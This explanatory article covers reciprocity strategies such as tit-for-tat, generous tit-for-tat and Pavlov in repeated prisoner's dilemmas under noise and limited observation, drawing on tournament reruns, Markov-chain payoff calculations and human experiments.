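# Reciprocity strategies for learning agents in repeated social dilemmas with noise and limited observation

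## What is a repeated social dilemma, and what can an agent fail to observe?

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all of them are worse off if all do so. For example, two boats that fish the same lake each earn more this season by taking more, but if both do, there is soon little left to catch. In a repeated social dilemma, the same participants meet many times, so each can base its behaviour on what the other did before. Direct reciprocity is the habit of answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Researchers have studied it for decades, at first through hand-written rules and more recently through trained AI agents.

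To reciprocate, an agent has to know whether its partner cooperated or defected, and often it does not know. It may then punish a partner that cooperated or keep rewarding one that is defecting.

### One round, and why repetition changes it

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table gives one player's payoffs, using the numbers from political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980.

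| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the partner does, so both players defect and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. The repeated game also requires 2R > T + S, so that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Over two rounds, taking turns gives each player 5 points, while steady cooperation gives each 6.

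Much of the theory, including *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022), uses a simpler special case called the donation game. A player who cooperates gives up c so that the partner gains b, with b larger than c. In the earlier notation, T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Defecting earns a player exactly c more than cooperating, whatever the partner does, which simplifies the arithmetic.

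Now suppose that each round is followed by another with probability w, and that the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the player's last move. A player who defects once saves c in that round, but if there is another round, the partner withholds b. The expected loss, w × b, exceeds the gain when w is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the player breaks even when w is one third. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting once gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so w has to exceed two thirds for the expected loss to be larger.

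Cooperation breaks down if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore can't affect the final one, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who reason this way can cooperate only if neither can foresee when the game will end.

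*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* invokes the folk theorem for the donation game. By this theorem, if another round is likely enough, mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. The theorem does not guarantee that players will reach mutual cooperation, and two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

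### Tit-for-tat and the tournaments

The copying rule above, called tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. Anatol Rapoport submitted it to both of Axelrod's tournaments, in which every program played every other, and it won both. The first had 14 entries plus a program that chose at random, and each match ran for 200 moves. Tit-for-tat averaged 504 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500. Constant mutual cooperation would have given 600 points, and constant mutual defection 200. The second tournament had 63 programs, and entrants did not know the match lengths in advance. Axelrod argued that tit-for-tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates at once, returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does, and is easy for other players to work out.

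Axelrod's two tournaments may be limited evidence for tit-for-tat. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the whole contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, with rules for escaping mutual defection, won 31%, so a different program might have won Axelrod's tournament with other random numbers. The field was also cooperative. Entrants had read about the first tournament's result, many wrote programs that would cooperate well with tit-for-tat, and players cooperated in 75% of all moves.

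Tit-for-tat's success also depended on the scoring rule. It can never outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has. It wins tournaments by scoring fairly well against nearly everybody. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) re-ranked the first tournament by matches won, and tit-for-tat came last. (This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol.) The paper then used the original scores to simulate a two-stage contest for all 756,756 ways of splitting the 15 programs into three groups. Tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, compared with 30% for the original runner-up.

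Noise is a more serious problem for tit-for-tat. Knight and his co-authors reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that any move would flip to its opposite. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost first place, finishing behind Borufsen's program, which now came tenth. They note that the test is not entirely fair, since the entrants would have written different programs had they known about the noise. But Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through some 45,600 tournaments of varied design, including noisy ones, and found no single rule that did well everywhere, so tit-for-tat is better used as a starting point than as a final choice.

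### Memory-one strategies and the four-state chain

Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy, meaning that its chance of cooperating depends only on what both players did in the last round. The family of memory-one strategies is small enough to analyse exactly. Four probabilities of cooperating describe each strategy completely: p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), where the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the partner's. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), and always cooperating is (1, 1, 1, 1). Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, is (1, q, 1, q), where q is the probability of cooperating after the partner defects. Pavlov, which repeats a move that gave a high payoff and changes one that did not, is (1, 0, 0, 1).

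When two such players meet, each round has one of four outcomes, and the probabilities for the next round depend only on that outcome. The sequence of outcomes is therefore a Markov chain. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) sets out the calculation, which must account for the players recording the same round in opposite order. If the first player records CD, the second records DC. The first then cooperates with probability p(CD) and the second with probability q(DC), so both cooperate in the next round with probability p(CD)q(DC).

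Take tit-for-tat against the random program from Axelrod's first tournament, which cooperates half the time whatever happens. Tit-for-tat's move comes first in each pair.

| Last round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| **CD** | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **DC** | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| **DD** | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Over a long match, the share of rounds spent in each state settles to a fixed value, here a quarter for each state. The long-run payoff is the average of the states' payoffs weighted by these shares, (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round, or 450 over 200 moves. In the actual tournament, tit-for-tat scored 441 against the random program.

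If each player does the opposite of what it intends with a small probability ε, an intended chance p of cooperating becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Any outcome can then follow any other, and Baek and colleagues use this to show that the long-run share of rounds spent in each outcome no longer depends on how the match began. Without errors, the start can matter. Two tit-for-tat players who begin with mutual cooperation keep cooperating, while two who begin with one defection take turns defecting forever.

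### Four things an agent may not see

The four limits below are easy to confuse but need different remedies. Suppose two software agents, A and B, are each supposed to send the other a data file every day. Sending a file lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3, so this is a donation game.

In an **implementation error**, a player does something other than what it intended, and both players see what it did. For example, B means to send its file, but a server fault stops it, and both agents' logs record that nothing was sent. A does not know whether B withheld the file on purpose.

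In a **perception error**, a player misreads its partner's move. Suppose B sends the file and A's spam filter deletes it. A records a defection, B records cooperation, and neither knows that the records differ. When A withholds its own file the next day, B sees an unprovoked defection. Faulty memory has the same effect. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* models players who recall a partner's cooperation as defection, or the reverse. Errors can also be asymmetric. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* studies players who judge each other by reputation, and it includes a type of error that makes defection look like cooperation, on the grounds that defectors have good reason to disguise what they did.

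When B's **action is hidden**, A cannot check whether B sent anything. It sees only whether its own forecasts, which use B's data, were good that day, and forecasts can also go wrong by bad luck. A never observes the action, even inaccurately, so it has to guess from the results what B did.

An agent may not observe other agents' payoffs. A sees every file arrive on time but doesn't know how much its own files are worth to B or how much effort B puts into the files it sends. A can keep a perfect count of who sent what and still not know whether the exchange is fair or how much B would gain by stopping.

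Evidence about an action can also be public or private. Both players see a public signal, such as a shared delivery log, while only one sees a private signal, such as A's forecast results. With public signals, the players can agree on when a punishment is due and when it is over. With private signals, A may punish B for something B has no evidence of, and B may count A's punishment as the first offence.

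### Learned agents and Markov games

Axelrod's entrants wrote their rules by hand, whereas a learned agent gets its rule from training. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, collects a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each available action. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can also play. An experimenter describes the game and its history so far in words, then takes the move from the model's reply. The model may have had no training for the game.

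Training helps even in the plain prisoner's dilemma. Knight and his co-authors entered the 63 old programs in a field of 272, and strategies tuned by automated search took most of the top places. The best of the old programs, Borufsen's, came 16th. The tuned strategies may have had an advantage, because their developers trained them against 170 strategies and the tournament drew its newcomers from an open library of such programs.

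In most situations where anyone would deploy such an agent, cooperation and defection stretch over time and space rather than being a choice between two actions in each round. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give this as the reason tit-for-tat does not carry over directly to the real world. The usual model is a Markov game, a repeated interaction in which actions also change a shared state, such as the stock of a resource. It consists of a set of states, the actions open to each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each player. In a partially observed Markov game, each player also receives its own, possibly incomplete, view of the state.

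*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) illustrates limited observation with a game called Fishery. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake, each on a five-by-five grid, and neither can see the other side. Fish appear young and mature as they swim to the other side. A young fish is worth 1 to the agent that catches it, and a mature fish is worth 3. An agent that leaves a young fish alone gives up 1 and gives its partner 3, provided the partner catches the fish. This is the donation game with a delay and no view of the other player's move. Cooperation and defection also become properties of a whole policy rather than of a single step, because an agent that walks left may be after either a mature fish or a young one.

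An agent therefore needs a definition of the cooperative policy before it can reciprocate. Peysakhovich and Lerer define it as the pair of policies that earns the two players the highest total reward, and they find it by self-play, training an agent against copies of itself. Agents that learned from the sum of both rewards left the young fish, while agents that learned only from their own reward took every fish they could.

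### Three tests for a reciprocal agent

A single score is weak evidence of how good a strategy is at reciprocity, because which strategy is better depends on the expected partner. In a simulation by Schmid and colleagues, pairs of players learned by trying out new strategies. Some players could use any memory-one rule, and others could react only to the partner's last move. With b = 1 and c = 0.2, the simpler players earned slightly more when the two kinds met, at 0.40 a round against 0.38. But two memory-one players earned 0.48 each when paired together, while two of the simpler players earned only 0.38 each.

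Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore ask three separate questions, which they take from their own earlier paper, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017):

- Does the strategy do well with its own kind? The measure is what it earns against a copy of itself.
- Does it resist exploitation? Here one compares what it earns against a defector with what a defector earns against a defector.
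- Does it make cooperation pay for the partner? This is the partner's payoff from cooperating with it, minus the partner's payoff from defecting.

Always cooperating passes only the first test, and always defecting passes only the second. When nobody makes mistakes, tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round with itself and loses only one point to a permanent defector over an entire match. It also gives the other player 3 points a round for cooperating, but little more than 1 for defecting throughout. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, call a strategy a "partner" if it is never the first to defect and full cooperation is the best reply to it. This is nearly the same as requiring a strategy to pass the first and third tests.

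Poor observation makes the tests conflict. An agent that punishes on weak evidence will eventually punish a copy of itself that did nothing wrong, which lowers its score when paired with its own kind. If it waits for strong evidence, a defecting partner goes unpunished for more rounds and has less reason to cooperate.

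## How much should an agent forgive when mistakes happen?

One mistaken defection ends steady cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. In the file-sharing example, both agents have cooperated so far. In round 2, a server fault blocks A's file. Both agents see that A sent nothing, and each keeps copying the other's last move.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | Both cooperate |
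| 2 | D | C | A defects by mistake |
| 3 | C | D | B copies A's defection, and A copies B's cooperation |
| 4 | D | C | A copies B's defection, and B copies A's cooperation |
| 5 | C | D | The pattern repeats |

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each agent now averages a payoff of 1 per round instead of 2, although neither meant to take advantage of the other.

The agents alternate like this until another error occurs. If that error turns the next defection into cooperation, both agents return to steady cooperation. If it turns the next cooperation into a defection, both defect until another error sets them alternating again. The two errors are equally likely, so over a long match with a low error rate, the pair spends about half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. Each player therefore cooperates in half of all rounds. A lower error rate makes each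 phase longer but doesn't change these shares. At a 1% error rate, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average, so tit-for-tat can still do well in short matches.

Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, gives a formula for how often a strategy cooperates with a copy of itself. Let p′ be the chance that a player cooperates after its partner cooperated, and q′ the chance after its partner defected, with errors included. If each player cooperates in a share s of rounds in the long run, then s = p′s + q′(1 − s), which gives s = q′/(1 − p′ + q′). For tit-for-tat with error rate ε, p′ = 1 − ε and q′ = ε, so s is one half for any ε above zero.

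The result is worse if errors can only turn intended cooperation into defection. A server fault can stop a file from being sent, but it is unlikely to send one that the agent meant to withhold. Sigmund gives the example of a player who wants to donate but has run out of funds. With such errors, q′ = 0 and s = 0, and two tit-for-tat players end up defecting forever because no accident restores cooperation.

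### The largest safe amount of forgiveness

Agents can recover from mistakes by forgiving some defections. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) credits Per Molander with proposing a mixture of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation in 1985. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied this strategy, now called generous tit-for-tat, in 1992. If each player forgives a defection with probability q = 1/3, a mistaken defection triggers two retaliatory ones on average before one of the players forgives. With a 1% error rate, a player cooperates with probability p′ = 0.99 after the other cooperates and q′ ≈ 0.337 after the other defects, so two such players cooperate in about 97% of rounds.

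Forgiveness has an upper limit because a partner can take advantage of it. In the donation game, a partner that always defects against generous tit-for-tat receives b in a share q of rounds and never pays c, so it earns qb a round. A partner that always cooperates earns b − c. Cooperating pays at least as well as long as qb ≤ b − c, or

q ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is two thirds. At exactly this limit, the partner earns the same whatever it does. This property also matters when players see different things.

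In a general prisoner's dilemma, a single defection and constant defection can set different limits. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gains T − R. In the next round, generous tit-for-tat punishes it with probability 1 − q, and it then gets S instead of R. The defection doesn't pay if (1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R. A partner that always defects earns qT + (1 − q)P, which must not exceed R. Both conditions hold if q is no larger than

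min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

For Axelrod's payoffs, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so the largest safe q is 1/3. A player that forgives 40% of defections would deter a constant defector, but not a partner that defects occasionally.

The table compares the results of different levels of forgiveness. The last column uses the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and no errors, where steady cooperation earns 2.

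| q | Cooperation with a copy, 1% errors | Cooperation with a copy, 10% errors | Constant defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.3 |
| 1/3 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 2 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 3 |

When errors are rare, raising q, the probability of forgiving a defection, from 0 to 0.1 recovers most of the lost cooperation. Raising it from one third to two thirds adds little and doubles a defector's payoff. At a 10% error rate, the step from 0 to 0.1 recovers much less, and further increases help more than they do when errors are rare.

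The limit q ≤ 1 − c/b also assumes an endless game without errors. If another round follows with probability w, the game may end before a defection can be punished. Errors also weaken the deterrent, because the player sometimes accidentally punishes cooperation or rewards defection. With both effects included, the limit becomes q ≤ 1 − c/(w(1 − 2ε)b). More noise therefore lowers the maximum q, even though it makes forgiveness more necessary.

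### Why generosity needed tit-for-tat first

Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation started with a random mix of strategies. Each strategy had one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. Strategies that earned more became more common. Strategies close to constant defection spread first, by exploiting indiscriminate cooperators. Once those cooperators were gone, the defectors mostly met each other and earned little, so a small remaining group of tit-for-tat players could grow and displace them. Reciprocity did not emerge without this group. Once tit-for-tat had spread, generous tit-for-tat replaced it.

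Payoffs explain why generous players could not have done this alone. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses c once and then stops cooperating, while generous tit-for-tat keeps losing c in a share q of rounds. In Sigmund's model without errors, tit-for-tat does better than constant defection once its share of the population exceeds (1 − w)c/(w(b − c)), which is about half a percent with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.99. For generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, the threshold is about 25%. At the limit of q = 2/3, generous players never do better than defectors, because a defector earns as much from a generous player as generous players earn from each other.

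Once the defectors have gone, the advantage shifts from tit-for-tat to generous players. With 1% errors, a generous player with q = 1/3 earns 1.88 a round among tit-for-tat players, who earn 1.00 from one another. Tit-for-tat can't return in the same way, since it earns 1.92 against generous players, slightly less than the 1.94 they earn from one another.

Generosity does not make cooperation permanent, however. A player who always cooperates earns 1.96 against these generous players, because it provokes retaliation only by mistake. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread, and defectors can then exploit them. Baek and colleagues found such a cycle, from defectors to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperators and back, in a model where players could respond to the partner's last move only in fixed ways. When they let players forgive at random, cooperation increased, provided that cooperating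 reduced a player's own payoff only slightly.

### Generous zero-determinant strategies

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with the same probability whether or not it also defected in that round. A strategy that also uses its own last move can forgive more selectively. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which are memory-one strategies that fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. Some are extortionate and secure the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin drew attention to generous ones, which bear the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation.

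The strategy ZD-GTFT-2 always cooperates after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it had cooperated itself and 1/4 if it had also defected. With Axelrod's payoffs and no errors, its average score falls short of 3 points by twice as much as its partner's does, so if the partner averages 2.5, ZD-GTFT-2 averages 2. The partner can average 3 only if ZD-GTFT-2 does too, which gives the partner a reason to cooperate.

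ZD-GTFT-2 is also harder to exploit than generous tit-for-tat. A player that always defects earns 1.89 a round against it, compared with 2.33 against generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3. But ZD-GTFT-2 recovers more slowly from mistakes. At a 1% error rate, two copies of it cooperate in about 93% of rounds, compared with 97% for two copies of generous tit-for-tat.

Knight and colleagues added the programs from Stewart and Plotkin's tournament to Axelrod's second tournament. ZD-GTFT-2 came first with 2.834 points per move, ahead of Borufsen's program with 2.825, generous tit-for-tat with 2.819 and tit-for-tat with 2.812. These scores differ by less than 1%, and other zero-determinant strategies were spread throughout the ranking. The contest apparently had no noise, so the result mainly shows that generosity did little to lower scores in a cooperative field.

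### What noisy tournaments found

Plain tit-for-tat loses its lead in most tournaments with noise, but results differ on whether the best programs are generous. Au and Nau recount two early reruns of Axelrod's tournaments. Tit-for-tat still won the rerun of the first, with a 1% chance of misreading a move, but finished sixth of 21 in the rerun of the second, with a 10% chance. In 1991, Jonathan Bendor, Roderick Kramer and Suzanne Stout published a new tournament designed to find strategies that perform well under noise. The effective strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did, and tit-for-tat did rather poorly.

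Au and Nau entered a 2005 contest with a program that tried to work out which defections were accidents. The contest had 165 programs and matches of 200 rounds, and each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The organisers did not tell a program when noise had changed its own move, so it could mistake a justified retaliation for an unprovoked attack.

The Derived Belief Strategy is a program that builds a simple model of its partner to predict how the partner will respond to each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. It starts by assuming that the partner plays tit-for-tat. When the partner has responded to one outcome in the same way several times in a row, the program treats that response as a firm rule.

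If the partner then breaks a rule, the program continues as though the rule still held and counts the violations. Once the partner follows the rule again, the program resets the count and treats the deviation as an accident. In the best version, the program treated the change as real after more than four violations. It chose its moves by calculating which would earn the most over the next 60 rounds against its model of the partner.

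This version came third with an average of 408 points a match. Tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2, and tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, came 30th with 388.4. The two programs that finished above this version each belonged to a team of 20 entered by the same author. The other 19 programs in each team recognised it by its opening moves and then let it exploit them. Au and Nau calculate that their program would have won if such teams had been limited to ten programs.

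The program gained its advantage by often reaching mutual cooperation while cooperating less with defecting partners. When the teams with accomplices are left out, it reached mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, about as often as tit-for-two-tats (55%) and far more often than tit-for-tat (33%). It cooperated with a defecting partner in only 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for each of the other two.

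Noise detection seems to have mattered. Au and Nau also entered a program that learned about its partner without trying to identify accidents, and it placed around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two. But that program differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise detection. Au and Nau's more forgiving variants of tit-for-tat, which didn't model their partners, finished between 11th and 29th. The best of them averaged 397 points, so simple forgiveness achieved nearly half of the improvement over tit-for-tat.

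When Knight and colleagues added 1% noise to their 2025 rerun of Axelrod's second tournament, programs that cooperated less than their partners generally scored better, which is evidence against generosity. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, slightly less than the field's average, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. The likely reason is that Axelrod's entrants had not prepared for noise, and a program gains little by being patient with a partner that handles accidents badly. How much forgiveness wins a tournament therefore depends on how the other programs respond to it, whereas the limit on q concerns whether a partner can profit from defecting.

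### How people play under noise

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle implementation errors. The 384 participants played repeated donation games for money, with a new partner for each game. After every round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Participants saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. The benefit of cooperating was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost.

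People cooperated in 32% of rounds at the lowest ratio, where constant defection is the only equilibrium, and in 49% to 61% at the higher ones. They also forgave first defections more readily when cooperation was worth more. When a partner defected for the first time after unbroken cooperation, participants kept cooperating about two thirds of the time at the three higher ratios, but less than 30% of the time at the lowest.

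This fits the limit on q. With w = 7/8 and ε = 1/8, the formula allows no forgiveness at a ratio of 1.5, where even tit-for-tat fails to make cooperation worthwhile. It allows q up to 0.24 at a ratio of 2, and up to 0.62 at a ratio of 4.

To test the effect of noise directly, Fudenberg and his co-authors held the ratio at 4 and varied the error rate. People excused a first defection 42% of the time when there were no errors, 77% when the error rate was 1/16, and 66% when it was 1/8. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. The drop from 77% to 66% surprised the researchers, who did not explain it.

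Most participants did not forgive at random, the way generous tit-for-tat does. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which mix of 20 strategies best explained participants' moves. In the noisy games with higher benefit-to-cost ratios, the common cooperative strategies retaliated only after two or three defections in a row. In a separate check that allowed for random forgiveness, longer memory still accounted for most of the patience, though the researchers call this check only a first step.

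Against the estimated mix of players at a ratio of 4, the more forgiving tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.67 points a match, slightly more than tit-for-tat (29.01) and much more than constant defection (21.04). The matches lasted only about eight rounds, so long chains of retaliation had little time to lower tit-for-tat's score. A strategy that defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more, 29.73. The researchers found no sign that people used it in that treatment, but a learning agent that tries many strategies might well discover it.

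### Can a partner exploit a fixed amount of forgiveness?

The main objection to generous tit-for-tat is that a fixed q is safe only for certain payoffs and error rates. Suppose a designer sets q = 0.6 for b = 3 and c = 1, just under the limit of two thirds. If the files later become less useful and b falls to 2, a constant defector earns 1.2 a round while a cooperator earns only 1. A partner that learns from its payoffs will stop cooperating, and the generous agent will lose 0.6 a round as long as it keeps q at 0.6.

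The objection is much weaker against a lower q. In a long game with few errors, the partner does better by cooperating as long as b/c is greater than 1/(1 − q). That threshold is 2.5 for q = 0.6, 1.5 for q = 1/3, and about 1.11 for q = 0.1. The error rate matters less. With b = 3 and c = 1, q = 1/3 remains safe until a quarter of all moves go wrong. Since even q = 0.1 restores most of the lost cooperation when errors are rare, a designer who is unsure of the payoffs can set q well below the limit and lose little.

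Random forgiveness also has an advantage over punishing only after a set number of defections in a row, because a partner can't predict which defections will be forgiven. Tit-for-two-tats never punishes a partner that defects every other round. With b = 3 and c = 1 and no errors, that partner earns 2.5 a round, more than the 2 it would get by always cooperating. Against generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, the same pattern earns 1.5. Fudenberg and colleagues confirm that alternating defection beats tit-for-two-tats in every treatment they ran. A program that could defect every other move also beat it in Axelrod's second tournament.

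An agent could instead adjust its forgiveness to the partner, as Au and Nau's program does. This approach is slower to punish a partner that has really begun to defect, and it opens a new loophole. The program resets its count whenever the partner follows the rule again, so a partner that knew this could defect occasionally and cooperate in between, making every defection look like an accident. Generous tit-for-tat has no count to reset, and each defection lowers the partner's expected payoff in the next round by (1 − q)b. To choose q, however, the designer needs a rough idea of how much the partner gives up by cooperating and how much it gains in return, which is difficult to estimate when agents can't see each other's payoffs.

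## When does Pavlov do better than tit-for-tat?

Pavlov recovers from mistakes without requiring the designer to choose a forgiveness probability. It repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, T or R, and switches if it earned P or S. As a memory-one strategy, this is (1, 0, 0, 1), meaning that Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. To follow the rule, an agent needs to know only its own last move and payoff.

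Suppose both file-sharing agents play Pavlov, with b = 3 and c = 1, and a server fault blocks A's file in round 2.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 2, 2 | Both cooperate |
| 2 | D | C | 3, −1 | A defects by mistake |
| 3 | D | D | 0, 0 | A repeats a move that paid well, and B switches from one that paid badly |
| 4 | C | C | 2, 2 | Both switch after mutual defection |

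If two Pavlov players are cooperating and A defects by mistake, A exploits B for one round, both defect in the next, and then cooperation resumes. Two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating until the next mistake.

This makes it easy to estimate how often two Pavlov players cooperate. If each player has a small error rate ε, a mistake occurs in about 2ε of rounds. Each mistake replaces three cooperative moves with defections, one in the round of the mistake and two in the next. Since a round contains two moves, about 2ε × 3/2 = 3ε of all moves are defections, and the cooperation rate is about 1 − 3ε. *Evolution of Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Play under Logit Dynamics* (Ochea, 2012) gives an exact payoff for two Pavlov players, which implies a cooperation rate of 1 − 3ε + 6ε² − 4ε³. That is 97% at a 1% error rate and 76% at 10%, compared with 50% for tit-for-tat at either rate.

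Generous tit-for-tat can do as well as Pavlov. When errors are rare, two copies of it cooperate in about 1 − ε/q of their moves, where ε is the error rate per move and q is the probability of cooperating after the opponent defects. This matches Pavlov at q = 1/3. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) describes generous tit-for-tat as less efficient than Pavlov at correcting mistakes, but this is true only when q is below 1/3.

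### When defecting against Pavlov pays

A player who defects once against Pavlov gains T − R in that round. In the next round, both players defect, and the player gets P instead of R. The defection doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, so R − P ≥ T − R, or

2R ≥ T + P.

The same condition determines whether Pavlov can resist a constant defector. Pavlov cooperates with the defector every other round, so the defector alternates between T and P and averages (T + P)/2, which must not exceed R. In the donation game, this means b ≥ 2c. Tit-for-tat needs only b > c to make cooperation worthwhile in a long game with few errors.

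Axelrod's payoffs lie exactly on the boundary, since 2 × 3 = 5 + 1. Defecting once against Pavlov gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round, so it is worthwhile if there is any chance that the game ends before the next round. Mistakes also favour defection. At a 1% error rate, a constant defector averages 2.985 points a round against Pavlov, while two Pavlov players average 2.95. A test with Axelrod's payoffs is therefore a poor guide to how Pavlov performs when cooperation is worth more.

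Errors also raise the required benefit in the donation game. Ochea's formulas give a minimum b/c of 2.04 at a 1% error rate and 2.56 at a 10% error rate.

A slower version of Pavlov can work below b = 2c. Baek and colleagues consider strategies of the form (1, 0, 0, x), which return to cooperation after mutual defection with probability x. Without errors, such a strategy deters a constant defector if x ≤ (b − c)/c, so with b = 1.5 and c = 1, x can be as high as 1/2. But recovery takes longer, because both players must return to cooperation in the same round. With x = 1/2, they need six rounds on average to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, whereas ordinary Pavlov needs one.

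### Why exploiting cooperators can protect cooperation

Pavlov exploits a constant cooperator. If either player defects by mistake, Pavlov soon starts defecting while its partner keeps cooperating. This earns Pavlov the temptation payoff T, so it continues until another mistake occurs. Over a long match, it defects in half of all rounds.

The table shows payoffs per round with b = 3, c = 1 and 1% errors. Generous tit-for-tat uses q = 1/3.

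| Strategy | With a copy of itself | Constant cooperator's payoff against it | Constant defector's payoff against it | Its own payoff against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1.94 | 1.96 | 1.02 | −0.31 |
| Pavlov | 1.94 | 0.51 | 1.49 | −0.47 |

Constant cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players or generous ones, which then lets defectors invade. Among Pavlov players, constant cooperators earn only 0.51 against the residents' 1.94, so they die out before defectors can profit from them. Pavlov's weakness is that it loses more to a constant defector than either of the other strategies does, and the defector gains more from it (last two columns).

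In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund attributed Pavlov's success to its ability to correct mistakes and exploit players that always cooperate. They simulated mixed populations of probabilistic strategies with mutation and selection, and did not expect Pavlov to do so well. Pavlov could not have appeared in their 1992 simulation, where generous tit-for-tat won, because players there responded only to their partner's last move and Pavlov also responds to its own.

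Ochea's results complicate this explanation. In simulations where players tended to switch to the strategy with the highest recent payoff, Pavlov seemed to succeed only when there were no constant cooperators. This is possibly because every strategy in the model always keeps some share of the population, so if constant cooperators are included, a few always remain for defectors to exploit. When only Pavlov and generous tit-for-tat competed, Pavlov had the advantage. In Ochea's example, generous tit-for-tat took over only if it started with about 70% of the population.

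### The payoff ranges in which each strategy wins

Imhof and colleagues worked out what happens in a large but finite population in which players with higher payoffs have more offspring, or more imitators. Occasionally an offspring adopts a random strategy instead. The researchers calculated which strategy the population plays almost all the time when such mutations are rare, and the answer depended on which strategies were available:

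- **Constant defection and tit-for-tat:** tit-for-tat wins.
- **The same two plus constant cooperation:** constant defection wins.
- **Constant defection and Pavlov, with or without constant cooperation:** Pavlov wins if b/c is above 3, provided that payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction. When the effect is strong, b/c has to exceed about 3.6.
- **All four strategies:** Pavlov wins if b/c is above 2, and constant defection wins if it is below 2.

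Tit-for-tat never wins once constant cooperators are present, but it lowers the b/c threshold for Pavlov from 3 to 2. If half the population plays Pavlov and half always defects, then, ignoring errors, a Pavlov player averages b − c against other Pavlov players and −c/2 against defectors. A defector averages b/2 against Pavlov players and 0 against other defectors. Pavlov is therefore ahead only if b > 3c. When tit-for-tat is available, it quickly breaks up a population of defectors, so Pavlov only has to resist defectors once it is common, which requires b > 2c.

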